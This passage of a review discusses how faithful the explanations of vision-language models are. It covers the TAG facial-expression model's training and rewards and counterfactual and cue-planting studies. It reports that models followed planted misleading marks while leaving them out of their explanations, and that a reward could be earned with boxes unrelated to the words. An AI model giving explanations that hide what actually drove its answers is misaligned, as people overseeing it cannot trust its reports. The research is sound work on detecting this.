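Lin and colleagues first needed examples of good explanations. They took training photographs from AffectNet (87% of the total), FERPlus and RAF-DB, ran an AU detector on them and drew boxes around the active regions. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, then wrote an explanation for each photograph, using up to three of the detected AUs. This produced 318,269 examples.

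Two details of this procedure affect whether the explanations are faithful. First, the larger model received the list of AUs and boxes, but was instructed to justify each region by visual impression alone and to name the AU only afterwards. The explanation therefore gives a visual reason for choosing a region that came from the list. Second, when the model chose the wrong label, the program removed that label from the options and prompted the model again, until it reached the right one or ran out of options. For a sad face, the model might have produced an argument for neutral, then one for anger, and then one for sadness, and only the last would have entered the collection. Lin and colleagues think that this elimination makes the explanations more faithful than giving the model the answer would. But it also selects for arguments that end in the right label, regardless of how the model reached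 it.

In the first training stage, TAG learned to reproduce these explanations word by word. The second stage used reinforcement learning. TAG wrote eight replies for each photograph, a program scored them, and training made the better-scoring replies more likely. The score was

R = box reward + label reward + format reward

The label reward was 1 for the correct label and 0 otherwise. The box reward measured how much TAG's boxes overlapped the AU detector's boxes, as intersection over union (IoU). If TAG drew three boxes with overlaps of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, and the detector had found two active AUs, the program averaged the best two overlaps and gave a reward of 0.65.

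Each of TAG's boxes counted as correct if it matched any active AU. A sentence about raised cheeks with a box around the mouth could earn the full box reward on a smiling face. The researchers chose this rule to make training less sensitive to the detector's errors, but as a result the reward does not depend on whether the words fit the box.

### TAG's results

The table gives accuracy in percent with seven labels. POSTER is an ordinary expression classifier that writes no explanations, and GPT-5 had no special training for the task.

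| Model | RAF-DB | FERPlus | AffectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before TAG's training | 56.75 | 66.36 | 33.89 |
| GPT-5 | 74.05 | 67.84 | 46.91 |
| TAG, first stage | 89.02 | 81.01 | 50.00 |
| TAG, both stages | 92.80 | 91.50 | 67.03 |
| POSTER | 92.05 | 91.62 | 67.31 |

TAG surpasses all the specialised methods on RAF-DB and on the average over the three collections (83.78% against 83.66%). POSTER is slightly ahead on the other two collections, although Lin and colleagues write that TAG surpasses all the specialised methods. These differences are too small to matter much. TAG shows that a model can write explanations and still label faces about as accurately as a good ordinary classifier, but it needs far more computation and a separate second stage for each collection.

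The effect of each reward on RAF-DB is more revealing:

| Training | Accuracy | Overlap with AU boxes (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 89.02% | 46.73% |
| Adding the label and format rewards | 90.22% | 43.46% |
| Adding the box reward as well | 92.80% | 60.24% |

Rewarding TAG for correct labels but not for its boxes made it more accurate and its boxes worse. A designer who watched only the accuracy would have missed the decline in the boxes. With the box reward, the overlap also held up when the researchers checked it with a different AU detector (61.78%), so TAG had not merely copied the first detector's quirks.

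Taking the boxes out of the first-stage examples lowered accuracy on RAF-DB from 89.02% to 86.99%, so learning to write boxes seems to help TAG label faces, at least on average. But the box in a particular reply may have had nothing to do with the label beside it.

Five people also compared TAG's replies with those of the original Qwen model, and preferred TAG's in 66% of cases and Qwen's in 13%. But they were told to consider whether the label was correct, and TAG's labels were correct far more often, so some of the preference is probably due to better labels rather than better explanations.

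### A true reason that did no work

None of these measures shows whether the stated reason produced the answer. A vision-language model could label a smiling face happy because of Delzer and Bender's watermark, yet still correctly write "the lip corners are raised" and draw a neat box around the mouth.

A network can also show the reasons it used even when those reasons are wrong about the face. Huynh and colleagues trained their network for seven expression labels using a table, learned from noisy data, of which AUs belong to which emotion. The network followed the table closely, but only 24% of the AUs it relied on were present on the faces. With an established table from the psychology of expressions, the figure was 59%.

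Huynh and colleagues then attached a small language model that put the AU scores into words. When they set a relevant AU's score to zero, the text left out that AU in only 6% of cases. The language model had learned which AUs usually go with each label and wrote those regardless of the scores. A rule that suppressed the names of AUs with low scores raised the figure to 62%. The researchers conclude that training is not enough and that the design has to force the text to depend on the scores.

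### Testing the stated reasons

The other recent experiments use general pictures, not faces. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) removed one object, such as a backpack, from each of several thousand photographs and asked eight models the same question before and after. For each photograph, the researchers computed

shift = ½ × (sum of the absolute changes in the answers' probabilities)

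If the probabilities of two answers go from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.5, the shift is 0.2. Faithful explanations should mention the removed object more often when the shift is large. The correlation between the size of the shift and mentions of the object was positive but weak. It averaged 0.20 on one collection and 0.13 on the other when the models wrote their reasoning before the answer, compared with 0.30 and 0.26 when they answered first and explained afterwards. Reasoning written before the answer was therefore the poorer guide here to what had influenced the answer, even though reasoning that comes first looks more like a cause.

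In a manual check, about 88% of the edits and their descriptions were correct. When the editor redrew the picture without removing anything, as a control, the shifts were much smaller, so damage from editing does not explain the result.

In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) planted misleading cues instead. They took 50 simple pictures of coloured polygons for which Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model TAG started from, had named the colour correctly, and added marks indicating a wrong answer. The model then gave the wrong answer for 44 of the 50, and in 40 of those cases its explanation did not mention the marks. Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model, followed the marks in only 8 of 48 pictures, twice without mentioning them.

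Adding a written hint for the same wrong answer made Qwen2.5-VL-7B's explanations mention cues more often, but it also made the model's answers less accurate. The model was wrong on 49 of the 50 pictures, and all but 6 of the explanations mentioned a cue, but 35 of the 49 mentioned only the written hint, not the marks. Asking the model to state its evidence and acknowledge any cues did not reduce its errors. On 40 matched pictures, it was wrong 39 times, as often as before, and it acknowledged a cue each of those times.

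*Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) tests the causes that a model's explanation names, whereas the experiments above look for causes it leaves out. A program picks out the visual concepts in the explanation, edits them in the picture and checks whether the answer and the explanation change accordingly. On 120 general pictures, it found substantial gaps between what the models cited and what affected their answers.

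The same procedure would work on TAG. If TAG labels a face happy and gives the raised lip corners as a reason, the designers can lower the corners with an image generator, run TAG on the edited image and see how far the probability of "happy" falls.
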